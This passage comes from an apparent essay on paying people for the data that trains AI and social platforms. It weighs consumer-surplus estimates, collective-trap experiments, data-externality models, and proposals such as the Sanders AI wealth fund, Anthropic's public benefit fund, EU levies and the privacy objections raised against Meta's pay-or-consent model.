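| Meta | 3.64 billion daily users | $7.10 | $71 |
| Anthropic | 100 million users (assumed) | $68 | $680 |
| Anthropic | 5 billion people who have written online (assumed) | $1.36 | $13.60 |

The Meta figures support the barter view. If Meta paid out all its revenue, the average user would get $71 a year. In 2017, the median American wanted more than that to give up Facebook for two months. This comparison somewhat overstates the case for barter, because Meta earns more from an American than from its average user. But paying users a tenth of revenue would take half of Meta's operating profit for the quarter, which a legal settlement had reduced, and give each user 59 cents a month.

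The case is less clear for Anthropic. If it divided all its revenue among 100 million users, each would get $680 a year, while the median American user values all AI tools together at about $138 a year. For heavy users, the tools are still worth more than the cash, since the average valuation is almost $1,500 a year. These comparisons depend on a guess about the number of users. With 500 million users, each would get $136, about the same as the median valuation.

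Much of an AI company's money also comes from businesses. Employers pay an average of just under $75 a month for each Claude Enterprise user who doesn't write code, according to *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic also trains on consumers' chats, which can therefore improve a model that other people's employers pay for.

This weakens the comparison between $172 billion of surplus and $14.2 billion of revenue. The revenue figure leaves out what businesses pay, and Anthropic alone took in more than $14.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Businesses presumably gain from the tools too, but their gain does not pay the people whose chats helped train the models.

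### Computing, engineering and risk

The barter looks even better for users if the developer creates most of the value. Anyone can download the web pages in Common Crawl, but very few companies can turn them into a chatbot that people will pay for. Doing so requires computers, skilled engineers and enough money to keep going until the product works.

The costs are large. Anthropic spent $17.5 billion in the third quarter and made an operating loss of $567 million. Nolan adds that the company has committed to about $895 billion of spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. Meta's costs rose by 68% in a year, and after capital spending of $34.9 billion, it paid out more cash in the quarter than it took in. Investors could lose a great deal if this spending fails to pay off, a risk that someone whose forum post was used to train a model does not share.

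Anthropic's loss understates what it could have paid, because its costs included $2 billion for matching employees' donations to charity. Excluding those charges and share-based pay, it made a profit of about $2.6 billion, or 15% of revenue. Paying out a tenth of revenue would have taken two-thirds of that profit. But share-based pay is a real cost to the owners, so $2.6 billion is a generous measure of what the company could afford.

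High costs are a good reason for the developer to receive a large share, but they don't determine how large it should be. A company's accounts show what it paid for each input, and developers have paid nothing for much of their data. If chip makers gave their chips away and every writer charged for their work, the accounts would show data as the main expense and chips as free, even though the model would be the same.

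Asking what would happen without the developer's work doesn't help either, because a chatbot needs both the computers and the text. Each could claim all of the value, just as each half of the dishwasher repair could claim the full $1,000. Studies of how systems perform without user data can show how much depends on it, but dividing the proceeds still takes a rule about fairness.

### A gain can still be a bad price

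A large consumer surplus shows that users are better off with a free service than without it, but not that a competitive market would give them nothing more for their data. Workers can also gain from a job that underpays them. Suppose a cleaner would work for $10 an hour and the only employer in town pays her $15. If other employers moved in, they would bid her wage up to $25. She gains $5 an hour from the job but is paid $10 less than she would be if employers competed for her.

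The surveys are also a poor way to judge a user's bargain with one company, because they measure the value of having any search engine or any chatbot at all. A user who leaves one company can usually switch to another. Respondents in the 2026 survey used 2.6 AI products on average, and those who used several did not value AI significantly more or less than those who used one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think this may mean that the tools are close substitutes.

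Suppose someone's favourite chatbot is worth $20 a month to her and the next best is worth $19. If her favourite closed, she would lose only $1 a month, so the company behind it can't reasonably present the whole $20 as payment for her data. Chatbot companies together do provide the full $20, but she never bargains with them as a group.

It is also unclear whether the free service is payment for training data in particular. ChatGPT users who opt out of training can still use the chatbot. Companies might reply that they can offer this choice because most people don't opt out, and that the free version would get worse if everyone did. That is plausible if they badly need the chats for training. If they don't, the free service is mainly a way to attract advertisers or future subscribers, and the data is an extra benefit.

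### People who get nothing back

Some of the people whose data developers use never agreed to trade it for a service. A retired engineer might have spent ten years answering questions on a public forum and have no interest in chatbots. A developer can scrape those answers without giving the engineer any service in return. This is probably common, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues use an adoption rate of 56% for American adults, which leaves 44% who don't use generative AI.

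These people may benefit indirectly, for example if their doctor uses a chatbot to write clearer letters. But everyone gets that kind of benefit, including people who never wrote anything. A defender of the barter could say that the engineer wanted to help strangers and loses nothing when a machine learns from the same answers. That argument is convincing for the engineer but less so for an illustrator who loses commissions to an image generator trained on her pictures. Even if she enjoys using a chatbot, she may be worse off overall, in which case the exchange fails the least demanding standard of fairness, that both sides should gain. The consumer surplus estimates do not subtract losses like hers.

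### Users who would pay for everyone to leave

Someone who uses a service every day might still be better off if it didn't exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues tested this for TikTok and Instagram with more than 1,000 American college students in the summer of 2023.

Researchers first asked users how much money they would want to deactivate their account for four weeks while everyone else carried on as normal, a question much like the 2019 Facebook one. They then asked how much users would want if all the other participating students at their university had also been offered money to leave.

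Finally, each student chose whether all participating students at the university, themselves included, should deactivate their accounts together. This first choice involved no money. Students who chose the shared break were then offered money to leave everyone's accounts active instead, so a student who turned down $20 was giving up $20 to have all the participants deactivate.

| Average for four weeks, among users | TikTok | Instagram |
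|---|---|---|
| Payment wanted to leave alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment wanted to leave when others also had an offer | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |

About 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users made choices implying that they would have been better off if everyone had left the platform. Among people who didn't use TikTok, 83% were willing to pay for others to leave it.

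The averages also show how much it hurts to be left out. Measure everything against a world without TikTok, and let u be how well off an average user is on the app and n how well off they would be if they alone left. Then

payment wanted to leave alone = u − n

The experiment gives u = −$24 and a payment of $55, so n is −$79. Compared with a world without TikTok, the average user is $24 worse off using it and would be $79 worse off if they alone quit. They stay because quitting alone would be worse, and researchers who ask only about that choice record a benefit of $55.

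Bursztyn and colleagues ran the same experiment on map apps to check whether students were simply expressing a dislike of technology companies. Map users still wanted a large payment to accept a shared break. When the researchers asked TikTok and Instagram users why they stayed on an app they wished did not exist, the most common answer was fear of missing out.

The exact percentages deserve some caution. The researchers promised to carry out the shared break only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university, which never happened. Participants in the Instagram experiment had put the chance of this at about 45%, so they did not treat the question as purely hypothetical. But choices over money did not fully match what people said when asked directly. *Product market traps in social media* (2026), a later policy brief, reports that only 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer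 a world without it, compared with 60% in the experiment. For Instagram, 57% said so, compared with 46% in the experiment.

Fewer than half of Instagram users were willing to take part. Among those who refused, 39% preferred a world without Instagram, which lowers the overall share across both groups to about 47%. That is still surprisingly high for a popular free product, though students may feel more social pressure to use these apps than older people do.

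The result casts doubt on the Facebook valuations, since part of the $37.76 may have been compensation for being left out. Habit could inflate them too. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song attribute about a third of social media use to digital addiction, according to The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—Understanding the costs of social media* (2026). In 2019 Brynjolfsson and colleagues warned that their method leaves out harm to other people and harm that users don't fully appreciate.

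Search engines are probably closer to maps, because people don't feel left out when others use them. Chatbots are harder to place because it depends on the use. Asking one for a recipe doesn't affect anyone else, but an employee may feel forced to use one because colleagues who do are getting more done. Almost half of the respondents in the 2026 survey used AI for work, and they valued it more than those who didn't. We can't tell from the survey how much of that value came from the tool and how much from the pressure to keep up.

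Paying people for their data would not free them from a trap like this, and could make it worse. If TikTok paid its users, more students would join, and those who stayed away would miss out on more. Students who want everyone to leave together need a way to agree to do so, and paying users would give them all another reason to stay.

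## The view that the value is collective and should be shared publicly

The students who wished TikTok did not exist stayed on it because everyone else was there. People who sell their data can end up in a similar trap. One person's data often reveals or predicts things about others, an effect economists call a data externality. For example, someone who sends their DNA to a family-history website also reveals a lot about their brother, who never agreed to this and now has less reason to keep his own DNA private.

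If data works like this, a price agreed between a company and one user doesn't account for many of the people the sale affects. Some critics conclude that no individual price can be fair, and that the public should control how companies use data, share in the money it makes, or both.

### Two neighbours who sell for a dollar

In *Too Much Data* (2019), the economists Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar modelled a platform that buys data from people who resemble one another, so each person's data helps the platform guess things about the others. They found that this lowers the price of data and leads people to share too much.

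Suppose Ana and Ben are neighbours with similar lives, and each would lose $4 if a company knew everything about them. If Ana sells her data, the company can work out three-quarters of what it wants to know about Ben, which costs him $3. Selling his own data would then cost him only $1 more, so he will sell for $1. Ana expects Ben to sell, so by the same reasoning she also sells for $1. The company pays $2 in total for data that is worth $6 to it.

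| | If nobody sells | If both sell for $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | $0 | −$3 |
| Ben | $0 | −$3 |
| The company | $0 | +$4 |
| All three together | $0 | −$2 |

The company pays $2 for data that is worth $6 to it but costs Ana and Ben $8. Each neighbour knows what the data reveals, what the company will earn from it and what the other will do, so telling them more would not raise the price.

They could still avoid this if each trusted the other to refuse, because selling alone for $1 would be a bad deal. But the company can get both to sell by promising each of them slightly more than $4 if the other refuses and slightly more than $1 if the other sells. Each then does better by selling, whatever the other does, and the company pays just over $2 in total.

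In general, if L is what a person loses by being fully known and r is the fraction that other people's data already reveals, then

lowest price the person will accept = (1 − r) × L

With r at three-quarters, the price is $1. If r were below a quarter, each neighbour would ask for more than $3, and the company would refuse to pay the total of more than $6. The harmful sale therefore happens only when people's data overlaps enough.

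Even if rival companies bid the price up to the full $6, Ana and Ben would each get $3 and still be $1 worse off than if nobody had sold. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that competition between platforms does not fix the excessive sharing and can make it worse. This weakens the argument that users are underpaid mainly because a few siren servers face too little competition.

If the neighbours could sell only as a pair, for instance through a data union, they would ask for at least $8 and the company would refuse. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a different remedy: a trusted intermediary removes whatever Ana's data reveals about Ben before passing it on. Ben would then still have $4 worth of privacy to protect. This might work for a table of medical readings, but it's hard to see how anyone could do it for a discussion forum's archive.

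### Why a larger group gets less

In *The Economics of Social Data* (2020), Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan model an intermediary that buys data from consumers and resells it in the market where those consumers shop. The more consumers there are, the better the others' data predicts what any one of them will do, and the less the intermediary has to pay. With a very large number of consumers, the intermediary captures the whole value of the information.

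A simple invented case shows why. A company wants to learn something that a group of people have in common, such as how large a price rise they would put up with. Each would lose $4 if the company knew this exactly. Suppose that data from n people removes n/(n + 1) of the company's uncertainty, which is half with one person, two-thirds with two and nine-tenths with nine. When everyone else has already sold, one more person's data removes only

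n/(n + 1) − (n − 1)/n = 1/(n × (n + 1))

of the uncertainty, so that person can ask for only $4 times this fraction.

| People who sell | Loss to each | Price each receives | Total the company pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2.00 | $2.00 | $2.00 |
| 2 | $2.67 | 67 cents | $1.33 |
| 9 | $3.60 | 4.4 cents | 40 cents |
| 99 | $3.96 | 0.04 cents | 4 cents |

The company pays less for the data of 99 people than for the data of one. As with the ten dishwasher posts, each person's data is worth little to the company, but here the sellers also accept a low price because most of the damage has already happened.

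Removing names from the data doesn't solve the problem. In the model of Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan, the intermediary hides consumers' identities whenever this increases everyone's combined gains, and it still captures the value. A firm can profit from knowing how a neighbourhood shops without knowing who lives there.

These are models, and neither gives a value of r for a chatbot or a search engine. Someone's medical worries may be easy to predict from other people's, while their unpublished novel is not. Sharing data can also benefit others. Drivers who share their location help a map app warn those behind them about a traffic jam, and if the price reflected only each driver's own interest, drivers would share too little data.

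The same reasoning can apply to training data even when nobody loses any privacy. Suppose an illustrator fears losing commissions to an image generator. If enough artists with a similar style have licensed their pictures, the generator can imitate the style without hers. Refusing to license her own would then protect very little of her income, so she might as well accept whatever the developer offers.

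### Data as a relation between people

The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021) that technology companies mainly want insights about whole populations and have much less interest in any one person. A record of one woman's shopping is useful because it helps a company predict what thousands of similar women will buy. Viljoen thinks most proposals for reforming data law overlook this.

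Some reformers want to give people more control over their own data, and others want them to earn more from it. In *Democratic Data*, an earlier version of the article, Viljoen argues that both groups mistakenly focus on the relation between a user and a company, when the company collects data to relate users to one another. A woman who sells her shopping records can set a price for her own privacy, but she has no authority to set one for the thousands of other users the company relates to her.

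Viljoen compares two imaginary organisations that collect data about household water use. Watercorp is a company that makes money from the data, while Waterorg manages water for the public. A right to payment would treat the two alike, since both collect the same data from the same households. Viljoen would instead ask whose interests the data serves and whether the people it affects have a say in that.

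This view's remedy is democratic control over what data organisations collect and why. That could mean banning a use that every customer has accepted, because of its effects on other people. It could also mean collecting data that some individuals would rather withhold, as a census does. Of the four standards of fairness, this remedy comes closest to terms without domination, but it would give a say to everyone affected, including people who never used the service.

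Viljoen's argument is mostly about who decides, whereas the proposals now in politics are mostly about who gets the money.

### Half the stock of the largest AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June 2026. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest American AI companies, paid in stock that a public fund would hold. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the fund would be worth about $7 trillion at current valuations and could start by paying out 5% a year. That is $350 billion, or a little over $1,000 for each of about 340 million Americans.

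Sanders bases the claim partly on data. He describes AI as built on "the collective knowledge of humanity", and in a video quoted by The Washington Times (2026) he listed books, songs, journalism, computer code and scientific research among its foundations. He also wants to protect jobs and give the public power over the technology. None of these reasons explains why the figure is 50%, and it isn't based on an estimate of how much of the companies' value depends on data.

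A seven-member commission would manage the fund and use the fund's voting shares to block decisions it thought would hurt the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies that run both AI and other businesses would have to separate them so that the fund got its half of the AI business. The money would go first to dividends and later to public goods such as healthcare and housing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Calls For Nationalizing AI Stock* (2026).

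The dividend depends on the companies having money to pay out or the fund selling some of its stock. A company that runs at a loss, as Anthropic did in the third quarter, has no profit to distribute. Sanders' office says that if the companies lose value, they, not the government, will bear the losses. The government would have spent nothing on the shares, but the dividend would probably shrink with the fund.

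Critics quoted by Columbia Gorge News expect the tax to put American companies at a disadvantage and drive AI work abroad. A tax on existing stock can't undo investments companies have already made. But the bill would also tax any new company once its annual AI sales reached $200 million, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). An investor in a start-up would know that success would mean giving up half the stock, and a company with sales of $199 million would have a good reason to stop growing or move.

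The bill has not become law. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### A fund that a company sets up for itself

Anthropic announced a much smaller, voluntary version in October. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value above a baseline. If the baseline were $1 trillion, the initial 5% would be worth $50 billion. If the company's value then rose to $1.5 trillion, the board could raise the stake to 7%, worth $105 billion.

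Anthropic estimates that its total commitment is about 20% of its shares, including its founders' promises to give away 80% of their wealth and a program that matches employees' donations, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (ABC News, 2026).

The company presents the fund as a way to pursue its mission more flexibly. Its main example is workers whose jobs AI makes less secure. It suggests large donations to nonprofits or direct payments to "specific populations". These might someday include people whose writing trained Claude, but nobody has a right to a share of the fund. Under the 2021 memo, contributors would have held the equity themselves. Even if the company divided the first $50 billion equally among the 5 billion people who may have written something online, each would receive a one-time payment of $10.

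On 26 October, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported that the plan still needed stockholders' approval and that Anthropic had not decided who would run the fund or benefit from it.

### Levies on AI revenue

The main proposals in Europe involve a levy, which takes a share of what companies earn from AI without changing who owns the companies. Open Future, a European organisation that promotes freely shared knowledge, wants a levy on commercial AI systems trained on publicly available information. In *Beyond AI and copyright*, it proposes spending the proceeds on creators, public service media, museums and other heritage institutions, open content platforms, and AI systems run for the public.

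The stated reason for this levy is training data, which also determines who receives the money. Novelists can license their copyrighted work, but developers can copy very old books or openly licensed encyclopedia articles without paying anyone. Wolters Kluwer's *GPT-NL respects copyright* similarly notes that news publishers can negotiate deals for their archives, while most public-domain and public-sector material has nobody to negotiate for it. A charge on the use of a finished model can raise money for all of this material because nobody has to license each item first.

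Arthur Mensch, the head of the French AI company Mistral, has proposed a levy too. Every commercial provider of AI models in Europe, wherever it is based, would pay a share of its revenue into a central fund for new content and the cultural sector. At an illustrative rate of 1%, a company with €10 billion of European revenue would pay €100 million. Divided equally, that would give each person in the European Union 22 cents, but kept in one fund it could employ many journalists.

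Mensch justifies the levy by arguing that copyrighted works spread online without effective protection. In return for paying it, developers would no longer be liable for training on publicly accessible online material, according to ITPro's *Mistral CEO calls for AI cultural levy*. Companies could still sign licensing deals. The levy would probably cost Mistral's larger American rivals much more than Mistral.

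A study for the European Parliament (2025) gives some support to a compulsory payment. It compared several copyright regimes in an economic model and favoured a compulsory licence, under which developers may use any work at a royalty set by a regulator. Voluntary licences alone risked high negotiating costs and too little training data, while letting developers train for free risked discouraging new work. But the study covers only copyrighted works, so it can't be used to work out what anyone owes for searches, clicks or chats.

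Neither levy is law in the European Union. How the money reaches people would matter as much as the rate. Bot Populi's *Who pays for the commons* warns that if copyright societies distribute the money, professional rightholders will collect most of it and the people who built the freely shared part of the web will get nothing.

### A tax on data that a developer cannot account for

Nicholas Vincent, who co-wrote the 2023 definition of data labour, proposed in June 2026 tying the payment more closely to data. He assumes that a highly capable AI system gets much of its ability from public and user data unless the developer can show otherwise, and the developer has more to explain as the system's capability increases.

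To reduce its tax, a developer would list its datasets, document how it obtained each one and how much it used them, and run experiments to find out which ones improved the system. Independent auditors would check the evidence, and the public tax authority would set the rules. In Vincent's example, a system earns $10 billion a year beyond its costs and the law presumes that half of this comes from common data, so the developer starts with $5 billion of taxable income. If it shows that half of the data behind the system's abilities came from licensed or otherwise approved sources, the taxable amount falls to $2.5 billion. At a tax rate of, say, 20%, its tax would fall from $1 billion to $500 million.

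A developer that licensed all its data could avoid the tax. This answers the concern that taxing AI would discourage its development, because companies could grow without paying more tax. They would also have a reason to keep records of their data, which would help anyone trying to value it.

However, if the auditors accepted Google's licence for Reddit's archive as fair, Google would owe less tax under the scheme and the person who wrote the dishwasher post would still have nothing. To prevent this, the auditors would have to ask whether the aggregator had paid its users, or at least had their agreement. They would face a similar question about chats that a company collected under a default setting. Vincent's proposal is an outline for research and leaves many details open, including which companies would pay.

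### Who would be paid

Each scheme would leave out many of the people whose contributions are supposed to justify it.

| Proposal | Who would receive the money | Who would get no direct payment |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | Everyone in the United States, equally | Contributors in other countries |
| Anthropic's fund | Undecided, possibly nonprofits or particular groups | Anyone the company doesn't choose |
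| Open Future's levy | Creators, public media, heritage institutions, open platforms and public AI | People who supplied only searches, clicks or chats |
| Mensch's levy | Makers of new content and the cultural sector in Europe | Creators elsewhere, and most ordinary users everywhere |
| Tax on unexplained data | National funds, or preferably one global fund | Depends on how each fund spends its money |

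The American dividend doesn't fit its justification well, because it would pay only people in the United States for "the collective knowledge of humanity". If 5 billion people have written something online, no more than about 7% of them live there. Divided among all 5 billion, the same $350 billion would come to $70 each.

Other countries could tax AI companies as well, and a levy on revenue earned in Europe would apply to American developers. But Kenya can't demand half the stock of a company in San Francisco, and a levy on revenue raises little in a country where few people can afford a subscription. Speakers of rare languages, whose writing is hard to replace, often live in such countries. Vincent suggests that national funds could send some of their money abroad by treaty, though governments would have to agree to give money to people who can't vote for them.

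An equal dividend also ignores differences in what people contributed or lost. The retired engineer who spent ten years answering questions would receive the same $1,000 as someone who has never posted anything. Lanier made this complaint about free services, and it applies to cash payments too. An illustrator who had lost $10,000 in commissions would also get $1,000.

Supporters can reply that dividing the money by contribution would require measurements that may not exist, and that almost everyone has contributed something, if only by clicking on search results. Much of the most useful text was also written by people who died long ago, and nobody alive deserves a larger share of the value of Shakespeare's work than anyone else. Equal shares are a reasonable way to divide the value of inherited work but a less reasonable way to pay someone who spent ten years answering questions, and most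 training data includes both kinds of work.

Another question is why AI companies should owe this debt when others don't. Law firms and newspapers also depend on public knowledge, and governments collect ordinary taxes from them without taking half their shares. One possible answer is that a developer copies far more material than any law firm could read, and sells a product that can replace the people who wrote it. That is a good reason to treat AI differently, but it is partly about lost jobs, and that part would also apply to a machine that replaced people without using their data.

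### Who would control the fund

Public ownership would give the government a financial interest in the companies it regulates. Suppose Congress considered a privacy law that would reduce the value of AI companies by 10%. The fund would lose $700 billion, and a 5% dividend would fall by about $100 a person each year. Voters would have to give up some income to protect their data, and politicians who opposed the law could cite the $100 figure.

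The president and Congress would also choose the seven commissioners. A government that wanted an AI company to hand over users' chats, or to favour the government in some other way, could look for commissioners who would vote for that. The bipartisan list makes this harder but not impossible. Viljoen's Waterorg has the same weakness, since public bodies can misuse household data too.

Anthropic's fund will be a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic would control it at first. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects the majority of the board that could add more shares. The co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Neither the trustees nor the founders answer to the people who supplied the data. The fund will not use its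 Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations, which limits one kind of misuse.

Even a fund that nobody captured would not have helped Ana and Ben much. The company gained $4 from their data. If the government had taxed away all of it and divided it between them, each would have received $3 in total but lost $4. Sharing the proceeds can make everyone better off only if the data is worth more to the company than its sale costs the people it describes. When it is worth less, those people need someone who can stop the sale. Of these five proposals, only the Sanders bill would give representatives of the public a vote inside the companies, but those representatives would be voting on a sale that made money for their own fund.

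## The view that data should be protected, not paid for

Many privacy campaigners would rather prevent a sale like Ana and Ben's than divide up the money from it. They agree with Lanier that companies have too much power over users. But they think payment would give people one more reason to hand over data that companies shouldn't collect at all.

In 2019 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a "data dividend", a payment to people from the proceeds of their data. Privacy groups promised to oppose it, according to the Benton Institute's *Privacy Groups Disturbed by California Governor's Data-Dividend Plan*. One of them was the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American group that campaigns for civil liberties online.

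The EFF also opposes discounts for people who accept tracking. AT&T, for example, planned to take $5 to $10 a month off the phone bills of customers who agreed to more targeted ads. In *Paying for Privacy and the Personal Data Economy*, Elvy (2017) found that deals in which companies buy data directly from people raise similar problems to deals in which people pay extra to keep their data out of advertising.

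Paying for data and charging for privacy can leave customers with the same prices. In an invented example, one phone company charges $30 a month and gives $5 back to customers who accept tracking, while another charges $25 and adds $5 for customers who refuse. Both services cost $25 with tracking and $30 without, even though the first company seems to pay for data and the second to charge for privacy. A data dividend would differ from a charge for privacy only if companies couldn't raise their other prices to cover it.

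### Poorer people would sell first

The EFF expects data dividends to appeal most to people on low incomes, because an extra $5 a month matters far more to someone behind on the rent than to a banker. Companies already use data to discriminate against people on low incomes. In Malwarebytes' *Will pay-for-privacy be the new normal?*, the EFF lawyer Adam Schwartz warns of "privacy-haves" and "have-nots".

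Poorer people might also sell their data on worse terms. Collis, Moehring and colleagues (2022) measured how much money people wanted for sharing their social media data, using a method that gave participants a reason to answer honestly. Women, Black people and people on low incomes put systematically lower values on their data than others.

Suppose a company wants the same data from two people, one of whom would accept $5 and the other $50. If it offers both $10, only the first will sell. But a company with years of data about both is well placed to guess what each would accept, and could then pay one ten times as much as the other. People who would accept a low price aren't always under pressure, though, since some may just care less about their social media data.

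Selling data can also harm poorer people more. The EFF gives the example of the name of someone's high school, which most people would share for free. A mortgage company might use it to infer that the person belongs to a group less likely to repay, and refuse them a loan that someone who can buy a house with cash wouldn't need.

Privacy is already unequal, even without payments for data. Salinger Privacy's *Paying for privacy* (2020) points out that people in financial difficulty often have to disclose more about themselves to get support, and that iPhones, which have extra privacy features, cost two to three times as much as Android phones.

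### A right that people could sign away

Grant (2019), in *Privacy is a Human Right*, argues that privacy is a right and not a piece of property, so it should not be sold like a car, whose seller has no further say in where it goes. The EFF compares privacy to freedom of speech, which it says nobody would put a price on.

Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues (2026), in *Personal Data as a Human Right*, base a similar claim on human dignity. They describe personal data as "emanations of the person" and cite Kant's principle that we should never treat people merely as means. They want core protections to bind companies even when a user agrees to waive them. Billions of people trade their data for free services, but they attribute this to lock-in, limited understanding and weak bargaining power. If they are right, the fact that so many people accept the trade is poor evidence that it is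 fair.

Market prices are also a poor measure of what people stand to lose. The EFF reports that companies sell lists of 1,000 people with conditions such as depression or anorexia for $79, or about eight cents a person. Someone on such a list could lose far more than that if an employer saw it.

People do sell parts of their right to free speech, which weakens the comparison with data. An employee who settles a dispute may take money to keep quiet about it, and people sell memoirs that reveal more than a search history would. Wolters Kluwer's *The DMA's Teeth* makes a more extreme comparison, to citizens selling their livers. Few people would allow that, even if the seller were willing. The difficulty is deciding which data people should be free to sell, as they are with a memoir, and which should be barred from sale, like a liver.

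Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues think limits that users cannot waive matter most for the profiles and predictions that companies infer about people. Their argument is weaker for data anonymised or combined so thoroughly that nobody can identify an individual.

### Payment as permission

Small payments might benefit companies more than users. Facebook's revenue in 2019 averaged about $7 per user per quarter, so the EFF expects a dividend of perhaps a few dollars a year. Meta earns more per user now, but a tenth of that would still be a small payment. Companies that paid it could, in the EFF's words, "wipe their hands of concerns about privacy" while collecting as much data as before.

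Suppose an app records where its users sleep and sells the information to advertisers. A user who finds out can complain that nobody asked her permission. If the app had paid her $3 last year, the company could reply that she accepted the money. A politician who wanted to ban the practice would also have to explain to voters why they should lose the payments.

This is a prediction about how courts and politicians would react to companies paying users for data. Europe has tried something similar, except that users pay the companies.

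### What Meta charges for privacy in Europe

European law requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, such as the person's consent. Court rulings effectively left Meta with consent as its only basis for targeted advertising, according to Taylor Wessing's *Meta's 'pay or ok' dilemma*. In November 2023 Meta gave Facebook and Instagram users in the EU a choice between agreeing to personalised ads and paying a monthly subscription to see no ads.

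Meta listed these monthly fees in its March 2026 compliance report:

| | On a computer | In a phone app |
|---|---|---|
| First account | €5.99 | €7.99 |
| Each further Facebook or Instagram account | €4 | €5 |
| Adding a WhatsApp account | €3 | €4 |

Someone who subscribes to both Facebook and Instagram on a phone pays €12.99 a month, or about €156 a year. That is 1.3% of a €12,000 income and about 0.26% of a €60,000 income.

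The fee buys only partial privacy, because Meta stops using subscribers' data for personalised ads but still personalises the other content they see. The subscription also removes the ads themselves, and some people would pay for that even if they didn't mind tracking. The number of subscribers would therefore be a poor measure of how much Europeans value their privacy.

### What the regulators objected to

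The Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest platforms, requires Meta to get users' consent before combining their personal data across its services. Meta must also offer a less personalised but equivalent service to users who refuse. On 23 April 2025 the European Commission decided that the choice between consent and payment did not meet this requirement, and fined Meta €200 million (SCL, *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act*, 2025).

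The fine was about half a day's revenue for Meta, which took in about €150 billion in 2024 (Euronews, 2026). The law allows fines of up to 10% of annual turnover, so the maximum would have been about €15 billion.

The decision covered only the period from March to November 2024. Meta then added a free option with less personalised ads, which uses less data but interrupts browsing with ad breaks. After more pressure from the Commission, Meta introduced new screens in January 2026. Users first choose between subscribing and seeing ads, and those who choose ads then choose between personalised and less personalised ones.

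The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026), argues that this still breaks the law. It wants Meta to show all three options together at the start. It also objects to the ad breaks, arguing that having less data about someone is no reason to interrupt them. It thinks Meta probably preselects personalised ads for most existing users, because those ads were the default on the earlier screens.

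Three campaign groups go further in Check My Ads' *Joint open letter to enforce the Digital Markets Act* (2026). They point out that the less personalised ads still depend on data about what people view, and call the new arrangement "consent-consent-or-pay". They want a free version with ads that use no personal data. Both BEUC and the campaign groups have asked the Commission to impose periodic penalties until Meta complies.

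Writing on Meta's behalf, Lamb (2025) calls the original decision "incorrect and unlawful" in *Why the Commission's Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* and says it ignores a 2023 judgment by the EU's highest court. Meta has appealed against the fine and, according to MLex's *Meta contests EU fine for breaching DMA at court* (2025), says the Commission misjudged the ad-free option and disregarded the views of data protection authorities. In December 2025 the Commission said it would gather evidence on the new screens once Meta had introduced them, in a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Meta to Offer New Ad Preferences in the EU*.

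The dispute gives some support to the worry that a price helps a company keep collecting data. Meta still cites the subscription as evidence that its users consent freely. But the Commission did not accept a paid alternative as enough, and Europeans can now get less tracking without paying if they put up with ad breaks.

### Workers are both protected and paid

People who favour payment can reply that labour law provides both protection and pay. Builders earn a wage and can't sign away their right to a safe site. Poorer people are more likely to take dangerous jobs, but governments usually respond by making those jobs safer rather than banning pay for them. Jonker's comparison between users and workers, which rests on their weak bargaining position, also supports this reply.

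Alvarez-Pallete and colleagues support data dividends and data cooperatives, provided that nobody can pay to get around the basic protections. They reject the idea of personal data as a mere commodity, but their view is still far from the EFF's position that privacy should never have a price.

The comparison with labour has limits. A worker can resign, but someone who has sold her medical history can't take it back and may never learn who has it. Other data matters less as it ages, and the EFF itself notes that companies have to keep collecting more. A law could ban the sale of diagnoses but let people license a month of searches, though a model trained on those searches would keep what it had learned after the licence ended.

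### What a ban on payment would leave in place

Banning payment for data would not stop companies from collecting it for free, so a ban by itself would leave users with neither privacy nor money. The EFF recognizes this and wants laws that require opt-in consent, limit companies to the data they need to serve the user, and let people sue when companies violate their privacy. If lawmakers adopted all of these measures, users would have much less need for payment as a remedy.

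Even if a court rules that data is a form of payment, companies might still be allowed to offer services in exchange for it. German consumer groups have challenged Facebook's 2015 claim that it "is and remains free". In November 2026 Advocate General Laila Medina, who advises the EU's highest court, proposed that a company should not call a service free if users must hand over data for commercial use. Under her proposal, companies could still trade services for data, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *A social network is not free when you pay with your data* (2026). The opinion is not binding, and the judges have yet to rule.

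Paying users for each piece of data might reduce how much is collected. Suppose a company's app records a user's location 1,000 times a month. A hundred of those readings earn the company 2 cents each, and the other 900 earn a tenth of a cent each. If the readings are free, the company collects them all. If it has to pay the user 1 cent for each, it collects only the hundred valuable ones. She gets $1 a month, and the company learns much less about her. A flat payment of $1 a month would not have this effect, because the company would owe her the same amount however much it recorded.

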